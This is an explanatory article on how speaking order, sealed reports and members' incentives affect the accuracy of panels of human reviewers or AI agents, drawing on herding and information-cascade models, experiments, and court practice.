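# Who should speak first when several AI agents or reviewers deliberate

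## How can hearing others first make a panel less accurate?

Courts, medical boards, editorial committees and central banks ask several people the same question because a group knows more than one person does. Condorcet formalised this idea in 1785 with his jury theorem, which covers questions with two possible answers. If all members are equally competent, are right more often than wrong and vote independently, their majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. But most groups talk before they vote, and a member who has heard the others no longer votes independently. The same problem now arises when AI agents check one another's work and when people review a case with an AI system. Economists have modelled the effect of speaking order since the early 1990s.

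A *panel* is a group of people, AI agents or both that must reach one verdict on a case, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release. Before hearing the others, each member looks at some of the evidence and forms an impression, called a *private signal*. This signal can be wrong. If it is right with probability 0.7, it points to the wrong verdict in about three cases out of ten.

A panel can gather these signals under several rules. Under a *fixed order*, members speak in a preset sequence, and each hears those before her. With *sealed reports*, all members record their answers before any of them sees another's. *Free timing* lets each member choose whether to answer now or wait and watch. Hearing others first can make a panel less accurate even under a fixed order, where members can't choose when to speak.

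### How evidence adds up

Suppose a listener gives probability q to the answer "unsafe". Her odds are then q/(1−q). If a member who is right with probability r reports an "unsafe" signal, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by r/(1−r); a "safe" signal divides them by the same factor. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = log(q/(1−q)) ± log(r/(1−r))

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, define a member's *strength* as log(r/(1−r)), where r is the probability that the member is right. Strength is zero for a member who is right half the time, 0.85 (in natural logarithms) at 70%, and 2.20 at 90%. The strengths of members who agree add up, so one member who is right 90% of the time outweighs two who are right 70% of the time (1.69), but not three (2.54). Strengths can be added only if the members' signals are independent given the truth,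 so two reviewers who have read the same misleading summary should not be counted as two separate signals.

A panel reaches its best verdict by adding up its members' strengths, each counted as positive or negative depending on which verdict that member's signal favours, and following the sign of the total. When the prior is even and all members are equally strong, this is a majority vote on the signals. The *welfare loss* of a speaking rule is how far it falls short of this best use of everyone's signals, including any loss from delay.

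### How members come to repeat one another

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be the better one, 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private signal, all of equal quality, and 99 of the hundred signals favour B. The one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first, and she goes to A. The second person can infer that the first had a signal for A. Her own signal favours B, so the two cancel out, and she goes to A because of the slight initial preference. She would have gone there with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up in A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

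The second diner is *herding* when she repeats the opinion already favoured regardless of her own signal, so her statement adds no information. She is right to do so, since A is the better bet for her, but it harms the people behind her. If she had followed her own signal, the third person would have seen one choice for each restaurant and gone to B, because her own signal favoured it. Everyone else would have followed. Banerjee calls this harm the "herd externality".

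A run of members who all herd is a *cascade*, a term from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They also show why a cascade does not stop by itself. A herding member does not change the public evidence, so if the next member's signal is no stronger than hers, it cannot outweigh that evidence either, and the same applies to each member after that. They prove that, under mild conditions on the signals, the probability that a cascade eventually starts approaches one as the number of members grows.

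This argument implies that even perfectly rational panel members, with no timidity or wish to fit in, would fall silent too early. The psychologist Irving Janis, whose work Ottaviani and Sørensen take as a starting point, blamed a series of bad foreign-policy decisions on a drive for consensus that suppresses disagreement. Such a drive may well exist and make the problem worse.

### Five reviewers

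The loss of accuracy can be calculated for a panel of five reviewers who must judge a system safe or unsafe. The two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, and each reviewer has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each states the verdict she thinks more likely, given her own signal and what she has heard. If the evidence balances exactly, she follows her own signal. The panel adopts the majority verdict.

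With sealed reports the panel is right whenever at least three of the five signals are right:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 83.7%

Suppose the reviewers speak in turn. The first has only her own signal, so she states it. The second also states hers. If it agrees with the first verdict, she has no reason to depart from that verdict, and if it disagrees, the evidence balances and she follows her own signal. Everyone can therefore infer both signals from the two verdicts.

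With probability 0.42 the two openers disagree. Their signals cancel, and the third reviewer is in the position of a first speaker. With probability 0.58 they agree. Say both said "unsafe", so that the log-odds of "unsafe" stand at 1.69. If the third reviewer's own signal is "safe", it brings them down to 0.85, which still leaves "unsafe" at 70%. She says "unsafe". The fourth reviewer knows that the third would have said so in any case, ignores her, and does the same sum with the same result, as does the fifth. The panel is right if the openers are both right, or if they split and the next two are both right, or if both pairs split and the fifth reviewer is right:

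0.49 + 0.42 × 0.49 + 0.42² × 0.7 = 81.9%

The whole difference of 1.8 percentage points comes from panels where the first two speakers hold the same signal and the other three all hold the opposite one. In 3.1% of cases, the first two are wrong and the other three are right. In 1.3%, the first two are right and the other three are wrong, so herding leads to the correct verdict. The order of the signals matters as well as their number. Two "unsafe" signals followed by three "safe" ones produce a unanimous "unsafe" verdict, while the same five signals in reverse order produce a unanimous "safe".

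A panel of three equal reviewers loses no accuracy by speaking in turn. If the first two agree, the third follows them whatever her own signal, but that signal could not have outvoted theirs, so both rules give 78.4%. Ottaviani and Sørensen make the general point that if only the last speaker ever herds, the panel reaches the verdict it would have reached with every signal in view, because she herds only when her signal could not have changed the result. A fourth equal reviewer does no harm either, since the last two signals can at most tie with the first two. In a panel of five, however, three reviewers may follow the first two even when their own signals would together have outvoted them. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no speaking order avoids this loss for five members of nearly equal strength, though markedly unequal expertise changes the problem.

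As the panel grows, the two rules part company:

| Equal reviewers, each right 70% of the time | Sealed reports, majority vote | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 83.4% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 84.0% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 84.5% |

The ceiling in the last column arises because each successive pair of speakers either agrees, which settles the matter for good, or cancels out. If each member is right with probability p, the first agreeing pair is right with probability p²/[p² + (1−p)²], which is 0.49/0.58 = 84.5% for p = 0.7. *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation* (Acharya, Park and Zaidman, 2025) derives this limit under the same rule for ties. The limit falls to 75.3% if an undecided member tosses a coin, as in the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, because the second speaker then sometimes hides her signal too.

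Many identical verdicts can thus contain very little evidence. If the first two reviewers agree and twenty more then agree with them, the panel still has only two signals' worth of evidence. This also makes a cascade easy to break from outside. In the example, one new piece of public evidence against the consensus, as strong as a single reviewer's signal, makes the next reviewer's own signal count again.

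Speaking in turn misleads people because it makes individual reviewers more accurate on average. In the five-reviewer panel, the third and fourth speakers are right 78.4% of the time and the fifth 81.9%. Averaged across all five, individual verdicts are right 75.7% of the time, compared with 70% under sealed reports. But the panel's verdict gets worse because the reviewers' errors now coincide.

People show the same pattern. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) had groups answer two-option questions in sequence, with or without seeing how often earlier participants had chosen each option. The laboratory groups had 10 to 14 members and faced 30 questions, according to the European University Institute news article *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020). On the 25 questions that most people got right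 on their own, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases when members answered independently and 160 of 200 when they saw earlier answers, based on adding up the figures in the paper's appendix. Individual answers improved, as in the model. In online groups of 100, the effect of early mistakes on easy questions eventually disappeared, but wrong majorities on difficult questions persisted to the end.

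The disadvantage of hearing others first depends on members being right more often than wrong. When most people are wrong about a question, independent votes reliably produce a wrong majority, and a few early correct answers may lead the group to the right one. On such questions, the online groups of 100 reached a correct majority 30% of the time when members saw earlier answers and 9% when they did not. The 15-person online groups showed no such gain, and the experiments included few such questions, so this reversal is less certain than the main result.

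### Bare verdicts and graded beliefs

Herding makes a panel less accurate because a bare verdict doesn't reveal the signal behind it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare members who see only earlier choices with members who also see the earlier signals. The two groups behave identically until the point when a cascade would begin. After that, members who can see signals keep learning. A person may follow the majority, but others still see her contrary signal, and enough contrary signals will change the group's choice. In the five-reviewer panel, the third speaker would only need to say "unsafe on balance, though my own tests looked fine". If the fourth and fifth reported their tests in the same way, the panel could count three signals against two, and its accuracy would return to 83.7%.

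A reviewer can reveal her signal by reporting a probability instead of explaining her verdict. After two "unsafe" verdicts, a third reviewer puts the chance of "unsafe" at 70% if her own signal is "safe" and at 93% if it is "unsafe". Her verdict would be "unsafe" in both cases, but a listener who knows how accurate her signals are can recover her signal exactly from the probability. Banerjee makes the same point with a contrasting case in which each person in the sequence announces a best estimate of some quantity and can adjust it freely. The estimates then converge on the truth because every announcement reveals what that person knew.

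A scale finer than yes-or-no can help, but three grades may be too few. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), considers speakers who choose among evenly spaced grades from 0 to 1 and are penalized by the squared distance between the grade and the truth. If members are right 70% of the time, adding a middle grade to a yes-or-no scale hides every signal. The first speaker's estimate is either 0.7 or 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1, so she says 0.5 whatever her signal, and so does everyone after her. Moving from three grades to five cuts the typical error from 0.5 to below 0.2. With five grades, each member's grade reveals her signal until one side leads by four signals, compared with two on the yes-or-no scale. A five-member panel then loses no accuracy, and the limit on accuracy for a very long line of speakers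 is 96.7%, up from 84.5% with yes-or-no answers.

Weak signals need a much finer scale. When members are right 51% of the time, going from three grades to 49 brings no improvement, according to the survey, because everyone still settles immediately on the middle grade or one near it. An "unsure" option or a coarse confidence scale may therefore be no better for a panel than a forced choice, and may even be worse.

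Partial disclosure doesn't fully prevent cascades on the wrong answer either. They can still form and last if each member passes her signal only to the next in line, because the verdicts of all the earlier speakers can outweigh a member's own signal and the one passed to her. The survey also notes that in conversation people often pass on one or two reasons and leave out their overall degree of belief. The ceiling also assumes that no member ever receives overwhelming evidence. If arbitrarily strong signals occur even rarely, someone will eventually contradict a mistaken majority and the group will eventually learn the truth, but possibly very slowly, which is little help to a panel of five or nine.

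Stubbornness can protect a panel's accuracy when candour is missing. Acharya and colleagues model members who partly believe what they would like to believe, that their own signal is correct. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time and give weight 0.3 to that conviction and 0.7 to a proper Bayesian calculation. A reviewer facing two verdicts against her then puts the chance that her own signal is correct at 0.51 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), so she holds to it and gives way only to a lead of three. This raises the long-run limit on the panel's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.7%, and a panel of five again loses nothing. The stubborn members are individually wrong more often than they need be, but this is acceptable if only the panel's joint verdict matters.

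### What the members want

The five reviewers each stated their own best guess. Whether real members do so depends on their goals, which affect many later results.

In the models of Banerjee and of Bikhchandani and colleagues, each member gains if her own choice is right and gets nothing for what her choice teaches others. So it makes sense for her to state her best guess, and herding follows. If she can also choose when to speak, she has a reason to let others go first.

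Ottaviani and Sørensen assume instead that members want *to look competent*. An observer updates his opinion of each expert's ability by comparing her statement with the truth when it comes out. The expert does not know how able she is. If the discussion already leans strongly one way and her signal points the other way, she concludes that her signal is probably wrong and that reporting it would probably make her look bad, so she conceals it. In their two-signal model, an expert who is right with probability r speaks informatively only while the prevailing belief is between 1−r and r. For our reviewers, that means between 30% and 70%, and two opening speakers who agree push the belief to 84.5%, outside that range. Experts therefore say the same things as under the first motive, but the remedy may differ because a finer scale of answers gives an expert who wants to look competent no new reason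 to be candid.

The result changes if every member wants *the panel to be right*. Suppose again that the third reviewer has heard "unsafe" twice and has a "safe" signal. If she and her colleagues all report their signals, her report affects the majority only when the last two reviewers also have "safe" signals, and in that case "safe" is the better verdict. She should therefore report "safe", even though her own best guess is "unsafe". If everyone reasons this way, speaking in a fixed order gives the same 83.7% accuracy as sealed reports, even when members state only their verdicts.

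Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, tested how far pay alone can shift behaviour. Participants received private signals and announced their decisions publicly in a random order. When the experimenters paid each person for being right herself, cascades formed, as in earlier experiments. When they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. When they paid more for agreeing with the majority than for being correct, cascades were common again. This scheme is cruder than the reputation motive in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where the observer eventually learns the truth. It more closely resembles a panel whose organiser cannot independently check the verdicts and rates each reviewer by how often she agrees with the rest.

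## Should the most or the least expert member speak first?

The five reviewers in the earlier example were equally good, so it didn't matter who spoke first. On most panels, some members know more than others, so the order can matter. One traditional answer is the *anti-seniority order*, in which members speak from least to most expert. The idea is that juniors will say what they think only if they have not yet heard their seniors. Ottaviani and Sørensen modeled this idea and found that it holds for some panels but fails for others that look much the same.

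In their model, everyone knows how often each expert is right. Each expert speaks once and gives one of two answers. A decision maker listens, works out which statements carry information, adds up the strengths of the experts who made them, and picks the more likely verdict. Several of the results depend on her weighing the statements this way instead of counting votes. As described earlier, the experts want to look competent once the truth comes out.

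### Why an expert hides an unlikely signal

Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or poor, and right half the time. Nobody knows which, including the reviewer. Overall, she has a 70% chance of being right. If observers take her statement as an honest report of her signal, they raise the probability that she is good from 50% to 64% when the statement proves correct and lower it to 17% when it proves wrong.

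Now two colleagues of the same quality have said "unsafe", and her own signal is "safe". She still puts the chance of "unsafe" at 70%. Her expected reputation would be 50% if she said "unsafe" (0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 17%) and 31% if she said "safe". So she says "unsafe" whichever signal she gets. Observers can work this out, so they learn nothing from her statement, and her reputation stays at 50% whatever the truth turns out to be.

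In general, an expert reports her signal only if it still points to the likelier verdict when combined with what she has heard. Let q be the probability of "unsafe" given the discussion so far, and r the probability that her signal is correct. A "safe" signal outweighs the discussion only if q is at most r, and an "unsafe" signal does so only if q is at least 1−r. She therefore speaks truthfully when q lies in the range mentioned earlier, [1−r, r], and herds outside it. Equivalently, she speaks truthfully as long as her own strength at least equals the net strength of everything revealed before her.

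More accurate reviewers stay candid over a wider range of group beliefs. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time will give her own view when the group's belief is anywhere from 10% to 90%. The argument for hearing less expert members first is that a strong expert can still speak her mind after weaker ones have shifted the group's belief somewhat, while a weak expert often can't after a strong one has spoken.

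Even this account of candour is optimistic, because Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the panel reaches the most informative equilibrium available. The model always has another equilibrium, in which nobody's statement is informative and observers rightly ignore them all. Later theory has added other ways reputation can distort advice. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) lists several, including committees that present a united front to outsiders and transparency rules that backfire by encouraging members to conform.

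### When the best member opens

An expert is decisive if she is stronger than all the others combined. The best verdict is then the one her signal favours. She can speak candidly at any point because the others can never move the belief so far that her signal couldn't reverse the verdict, so every order gives the same result.

A top expert who is not decisive should not speak first. No colleague's own evidence is strong enough to override her answer, so they all repeat it whatever their own evidence suggests. For example, if three reviewers are right 65%, 70% and 75% of the time and the best one speaks first, the other two repeat her answer and the panel is right 75% of the time. If she speaks second, or speaks last after the weakest reviewer has opened, the decision maker gets all the information needed and the panel is right 78.5% of the time, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote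 her when they both disagree with her.

This assumes that both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. If one is more likely from the start, the most expert member may have to go first. Suppose a system is unsafe with probability 75%, and two reviewers are right 60% and 80% of the time. The weaker reviewer's own evidence can change her verdict only if the probability of "unsafe" is between 40% and 60% before she considers it. If she speaks first, she therefore says "unsafe" whatever she finds, and the panel relies on the stronger reviewer's evidence alone and is right 80% of the time. If the stronger reviewer speaks first and says "safe", the probability of "unsafe" falls to 43%, so the weaker reviewer's verdict depends on her own evidence. This is the only case in which her evidence could change the panel's verdict, and using it raises overall accuracy to 81%. *Information aggregation and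 the order of speech in debates*, a master's thesis (Demirbaş, 2013), likewise concludes that the senior of two career-minded experts should generally speak first.

### Four experts

Ottaviani and Sørensen's main example has four experts, A, B, C and D, who are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. Both verdicts are equally likely at the start. Each expert's signal multiplies the odds of the verdict it favors, by about 1.67 for A, 1.8 for B, 2.78 for C and 5 for D. A and B together multiply the odds by 3, so they outweigh C but not D. A, B and C together multiply them by about 8.3, which is enough to outweigh D. The best verdict therefore follows D's signal unless the other three signals all oppose it.

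If D opens, everyone copies her and the panel is right 83.3% of the time.

The anti-seniority order does no better. A and B both report their signals. If they agree, the odds are 3 to 1, and C hides her signal, which is worth only 2.8. D then reports hers, which is worth 5, so the decision maker follows her. If A and B disagree, C reports her signal, but the odds reach at most 3 to 1, and D's signal again outweighs the others. D's signal therefore settles every case, and the panel scores 83.3%, the same as D would alone.

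Swapping the last two speakers fixes this. Suppose A and B have said "unsafe" and D says "safe". The odds are now 5 to 3 in favour of "safe", a probability of 62.5%, which is low enough for C's signal to outweigh. If her signal is "unsafe", she says so and the verdict changes. A, B and C all have signals opposite to D's in 7.9% of cases, and the three juniors are right in five out of eight of those. The order A, B, D, C gives the correct verdict 85.3% of the time, the best anyone could do even if they saw all four signals. C still herds at times, but only when her signal could not have changed the verdict.

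From this example Ottaviani and Sørensen derive a modified anti-seniority rule:

1. Start with the least expert member and move up.
2. Before calling on each member, check whether some combination of earlier answers would make her herd. If so, set her aside and go on to the next more expert member.
3. Hear the person set aside at the very end.

The panel is certain to reach the best verdict if the procedure sets aside only one person, but not if it sets aside two. Herding does no harm when only the last speaker does it. The table applies the model to three panels of four, whose members follow their own signal when the evidence is exactly balanced.

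| Accuracy of A, B, C and D | Strongest first (D, C, B, A) | Weakest first (A, B, C, D) | A, B, D, C | C, D, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 65%, 69%, 73% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5%, 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5%, 85% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 85.0% |

In the first panel, the two weakest members, A and B, together outweigh either C or D alone. Once A and B agree, C and D both fall silent, although together they would have outweighed A and B. The modified rule has to set C and D aside and gains nothing. It is better for C and D to open, with the stronger of the two speaking second. That order also barely works in the second panel, because B's signal exactly equals the gap between C and D when they disagree. If D's accuracy rises to 85%, as in the last row, B can no longer speak.

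For any panel of four experts, some speaking order reaches the best verdict. But as the table suggests, the right order depends on how the members' strengths compare, and no single order works for every panel.

### Five or more

Five experts of nearly equal strength have the same trouble as the five equal reviewers, whatever order they speak in. Suppose they are right 66%, 68%, 70%, 72% and 74% of the time. Any two of them outweigh any one colleague, so if the first two speakers agree, each later speaker will go along with them. Yet the other three could together have outweighed the first two, since even the three weakest experts together outweigh the two strongest. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that letting a chair pick each speaker based on what the others have said would not help either.

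Panels of five with more varied expertise can escape this problem, so improving a member can make the panel worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a committee whose members, A to E, have strengths roughly in the proportion 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and for which the order D, E, B, C, A loses nothing. If D and E disagree, E is ahead by slightly less than one unit. If B then sides with E, the lead is slightly less than five, so C's view still counts and C can speak. If A and B are made very slightly better, the lead passes five, C stays silent, and the panel may go with E and B although D, C and A together would have outweighed them. Changing the speaking order can't fully make up for this. For members who are right about 69%, 69%, 73%, 77% and 80% of the time, the panel's accuracy falls from 88.3% to 87.6% at best. The loss is small and the example sits right on a threshold, but it shows that an organiser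 can't pick the best panel by comparing individual scores.

Choosing the order that keeps members candid for as long as possible can also fail to give the best verdict. In a committee whose members A to E have strengths 10, 11, 15, 20 and 32, every order that reaches the best verdict has someone herding before the end. In one such order, B, D, A, E, C, A herds if B and D agree. E is still strong enough to speak her mind, and if she disagrees with them, C can speak candidly as well. Herding in a well-ordered committee can therefore be temporary, unlike the cascades among equals.

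Ottaviani and Sørensen also conclude that a given amount of expertise is best concentrated in one person. A single reviewer with the combined expertise of three who are each right 70% of the time would be right 92.7% of the time, while the majority of the three would be right 78.4% of the time. The comparison is useful only if expertise can be bought at a constant price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen do not claim is realistic.

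### When the majority decides

So far the decision maker has weighed each statement by the speaker's expertise. Many panels count votes instead, which favours hearing the stronger members earlier. Suppose three reviewers are right 60%, 65% and 90% of the time. A decision maker who weighs their statements is right 90% of the time in any order, because the third reviewer's judgment outweighs the other two combined. Under majority rule, the two weaker members can decide the outcome if they vote before her. If the three vote from weakest to strongest, the panel is right only 81.3% of the time. If the 65% reviewer votes first and the 60% reviewer second, the second copies the first, so their two votes decide the outcome and accuracy drops to 65%. If the strongest member votes second, accuracy is 90%, because the last voter follows her whenever the first two disagree.

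In *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, Alpern and Chen (2020) study jurors who want their own votes to be right, like Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts, but the majority decides the verdict. They prove that, for three jurors with two-valued signals, a voting order can give the best verdict whatever the jurors' abilities only if the most able juror votes second. If she votes first, the others copy her, and if she votes last, the other two may already have decided the verdict.

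Most of their paper concerns signals that vary in clarity, so that even an excellent juror is sometimes nearly undecided. For three such jurors of different ability, they prove that the best order is always the middle one first, then the most able, then the weakest. Their informal argument uses "two yokels and a boffin", meaning two weaker jurors and an expert. The expert should not vote last, because the two weaker jurors would already have decided the case if they agreed. She could vote first, but when her own evidence is almost neutral, she does better to hear another juror beforehand, and the better of the other two is more useful to hear.

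For three jurors the order from most to least able also beats the anti-seniority order. Larger juries are too complicated for a proof, so Alpern and Chen simulated them. They took five jurors who are right 52.5%, 57.5%, 62.5%, 67.5% and 72.5% of the time:

| Voting order | Majority correct |
|---|---|
| Middle juror first, rising to the ablest, then the two weakest in descending order | 77.0% |
| Ablest to weakest | 75.5% |
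| Weakest to ablest (anti-seniority) | 71.5% |
| The worst order they found, with the two ablest last | 64.2% |

With the anti-seniority order, this jury does slightly worse than its best member would alone. Across a million random juries of five, when the anti-seniority order and the order from ablest to weakest gave different verdicts, the ablest-first order was right 58% of the time.

Members who care about the joint verdict may also do better when the stronger ones speak early. Alpern and Chen quote such a result by the economists Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione, who add that they can construct exceptions and doubt that general rules exist. *When Order Matters* (2026) gives some evidence from language models that debated in turn and settled on a majority answer. They were more accurate when the strong model spoke first than when it spoke last.

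Alpern and Chen prove that the ablest juror should vote first if jurors reveal their signals along with their votes. Later jurors can then see every earlier signal, even when earlier jurors copied the votes before theirs. The early votes still rest on the least evidence, so they should come from the jurors least likely to be wrong. If a decision maker weighs all the disclosed evidence herself, the order doesn't matter.

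### What courts have done

Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two courts as examples of junior-first rules. One is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea. The Mishnah, the rabbinic law code compiled around 200 CE, contains the rule, but only for capital trials. In other cases the eldest judge gave his opinion first (*Tractate Sanhedrin*, trans. Danby, 1919). The rule was one of several that protected the accused in capital trials. Debate had to open with the argument for acquittal, conviction needed a majority of two while acquittal needed only one, and judges could change their minds towards acquittal but not towards conviction. The rabbis were chiefly guarding against wrongful conviction, whereas in the model both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

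Commentators have disagreed about what the rule was meant to prevent. *Whose Opinion Is It Really?* (Bernard, 2018) gives two explanations. Maimonides, in his commentary on the Mishnah, held that the law forbade the other judges to contradict the senior judge once he had spoken. Israel Lifschitz thought they would be too embarrassed to contradict him. Bais HaVaad's *Higher Authority Defer or Demur* points out that Maimonides elsewhere read the underlying verse in nearly the opposite way. The Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, gives the explanation closest to Ottaviani and Sørensen's. In the translation on Sacred Texts, the juniors begin so that they will not base their opinion on their seniors'.

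The Talmud also mentions that Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi's court began with its juniors in every kind of case. According to Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36*, the reason was the exceptional esteem in which his colleagues held him. If his expertise was as great as his reputation, then under the model he was a decisive judge and would have done no harm by speaking first, provided that the court weighed opinions and didn't merely count them. Starting with the juniors is most useful when a judge's colleagues esteem him more than his expertise warrants.

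The other example is the US Supreme Court, where seniority means years of service. *Workways of the United States Supreme Court* (2001), a lecture by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, describes how the order of speaking and voting changed. In 1956 Justice Tom Clark wrote that the justices discussed each case in order of seniority and then voted in reverse order, the most junior first. By 1971 the two rounds had merged, and the chief justice both spoke and voted first. *Behind the Velvet Curtain* (Black and Johnson, 2018) describes the same practice today.

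So even under the older custom, the junior justice voted first only after hearing all eight of her seniors speak. Voting first may have spared her from casting a vote against theirs, but their opinions could still influence hers. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's terms, the informative statements came in the discussion, which always ran from senior to junior.

The justices themselves have noticed the effect. William Rehnquist recalled his disappointment, as the junior justice, that his contributions went unheeded because his seniors had already voted. After he became chief justice, he decided that the freer discussion he had once wanted was fine in the abstract but would contribute little in practice. Ginsburg, who spoke eighth, sensed some impatience when there was already a clear majority by her turn. Justices can still change their positions after the first round, and Black and Johnson cite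 a count in which at least one did so in 36.6% of cases during Warren Burger's years as chief justice. These accounts show that experienced people have worried about the problem and settled on opposite rules, but they don't measure whether one order produces better judgments than another.

### What the results depend on

Ottaviani and Sørensen's rankings all assume that a member can give only one of two answers. A finer scale might change little, since they report that experts still send only two distinct messages in a more general model with many possible truths, signals and levels of ability.

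The model also lets each member speak only once. If the panel in the four-expert example allowed a second turn, an expert C who had stayed quiet after A and B spoke could speak up once D had disagreed with them. The plain anti-seniority order would then do as well as the modified one. But members who expected a second turn might behave differently in their first, and the model does not cover this.

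Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that members' signals are independent given the truth. If able experts tend to see the same things while poor ones make different mistakes, agreement is a sign of ability, which gives members another reason to echo one another. Economists had studied this case before, but Ottaviani and Sørensen set it aside because the discussion can then no longer be analyzed one speaker at a time.

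The assumption that everyone knows how good everyone else is may be the hardest to meet. In the four-expert example, C is right 73.5% of the time and falls silent when A and B agree. If she were right 75% of the time, she would speak even then, and the plain anti-seniority order would be as good as any other. To measure her accuracy with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, the size of that gap, an organiser would need about 900 past cases with known answers. That may be possible for an AI agent, provided that the test cases resemble the real ones, but few human reviewers have such a record.

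The model assumes that experts know no more about their own ability than observers do. If they instead know it perfectly, high-ability experts always report their signals, however one-sided the discussion, while low-ability experts sometimes bluff. A late dissent then deserves extra weight because it is more likely to come from someone with good reason to be confident.

The model also assumes that members care only about their reputation. A member who has a stake in one verdict can be useful when the discussion leans the other way, because she will report opposing evidence that a neutral expert would hide. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare this with the British House of Commons, where the Speaker calls members from alternate sides. But if her bias is too strong, she will argue for her side regardless of her evidence, and the panel will learn nothing from her statement.

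## Is it better for everyone to answer at once?

No speaking order suits every panel, and for five nearly equal experts every order has some drawback. Sealed reports avoid this problem because members can't herd behind answers they haven't heard. But members also can't learn from each other, and on some panels that does more harm than herding would.

### When both verdicts start out equally likely

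In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, experts speak truthfully unless the prevailing belief is too lopsided for their ability. A belief of 50% is never too lopsided, so if the prior is even and nobody hears anyone else, everyone tells the truth. The decision maker then gets all the signals and reaches the best verdict, whatever the panel's size and mix of abilities. The four experts in the last section's main example score 85.3% this way, without anyone having to work out the right order (A, B, D, C).

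Members must not see one another's answers, but the decision maker must know who gave each answer so that she can weigh it. If she only counts votes, sealed reports can be less accurate than voting in a well-chosen order. For example, three reviewers who are right 60%, 65% and 90% of the time reach a correct majority in 81.3% of cases with sealed reports, compared with 90% when the most accurate reviewer votes second.

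### When one verdict is likelier from the start

When one answer is more likely from the start, a reviewer may give that answer whatever their own evidence suggests, even before hearing anyone else. Suppose the two reviewers in the earlier example judge a system that has a 75% chance of being unsafe. If they submit sealed reports, the weaker reviewer always says "unsafe", and the panel is right 80% of the time, compared with 81% if the stronger reviewer speaks first.

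The difference grows when there are more weak reviewers. Suppose the prior probability of "unsafe" is still 75%, one reviewer is right 80% of the time and four others are right 70% of the time. That prior is too lopsided for the four to report truthfully, so under sealed reports only the strongest reviewer's answer carries information. If she speaks first and says "safe", the probability of "unsafe" drops to 43%, and all four can then report truthfully.

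| Rule | Panel correct |
|---|---|
| Sealed reports from all five | 80.0% |
| Strongest first, then the others in turn | 86.7% |
| Strongest first, then sealed reports from the other four | 88.1% |
| Best use of all five signals | 88.8% |

Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest the mixed procedure in the third row, in which a few members speak openly and the rest answer simultaneously once the belief is close to even. It falls slightly short of the best because a first speaker who says "unsafe" raises the belief to 92% and silences everyone else.

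The procedure needs a first speaker whose evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior. Suppose 75% of cases are unsafe and each of five reviewers has evidence that is right 70% of the time. Every reviewer will then say "unsafe" under any rule, whatever their own evidence, and the panel will be right 75% of the time without learning anything from its members. This is a real risk for a panel that sees mostly routine cases. Asking members for a probability, or which way their evidence points, avoids the problem only if they aren't trying to look competent.

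### What a member can learn by listening

A colleague's report may also change how a member interprets her own evidence. For example, a reviewer may not understand an odd log entry until another reviewer mentions that the system had network access. Ottaviani and Sørensen speculate that such cases make open debate more attractive, but their model excludes them because it assumes each signal can be understood on its own.

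The paper does work out the case in which experts know how good they are. Suppose each of two reviewers is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right half the time), and each knows which she is. Suppose also that the two possible answers are equally likely at the start. Under sealed reports, the reviewers' answers either agree or cancel out, so the second reviewer adds nothing and the panel is right 70% of the time.

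If they speak in turn, a good second reviewer reports her own signal, while a poor one usually echoes the first speaker and contradicts her only about 27% of the time. The decision maker therefore sides with the second reviewer when the two disagree, and the panel is right 74.7% of the time. Sealed reports would raise that to 80% if each reviewer also stated honestly how sure she was, but a poor reviewer who cares about her reputation has a strong incentive to claim confidence.

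### When everyone wants the panel to be right

The experts in these examples care about their reputations and not about the verdict. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) studies voters who care only about the verdict. Its main result is that a panel of equally well-informed members generally gains nothing from letting some see the others' votes.

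The argument depends on when a vote can change the outcome, as it did for the third reviewer who reported "safe" after hearing "unsafe" twice. In a panel of five that decides by majority, a member's vote changes the outcome only when the other four split two against two. Under sealed reports she can't see whether they have split, but she can vote as though they had.

Now suppose that she votes fourth and has heard "unsafe", "unsafe" and "safe". Her vote matters only if the fifth member votes "safe", which again splits the other four two against two. If she has heard "unsafe" three times, she knows much more about the case, but the verdict no longer depends on her. Whenever her vote counts, she has learned from the earlier votes only which colleague voted which way, and that is no use to her when the members are equals.

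Dekel and Piccione derive a general theorem from this. Suppose all members follow the same strategy, the strategy uses their signals, and no member would gain by departing from it alone in a simultaneous vote. Then no member would gain by departing from it alone in any other voting order, including one in which some members vote together and the rest vote later.

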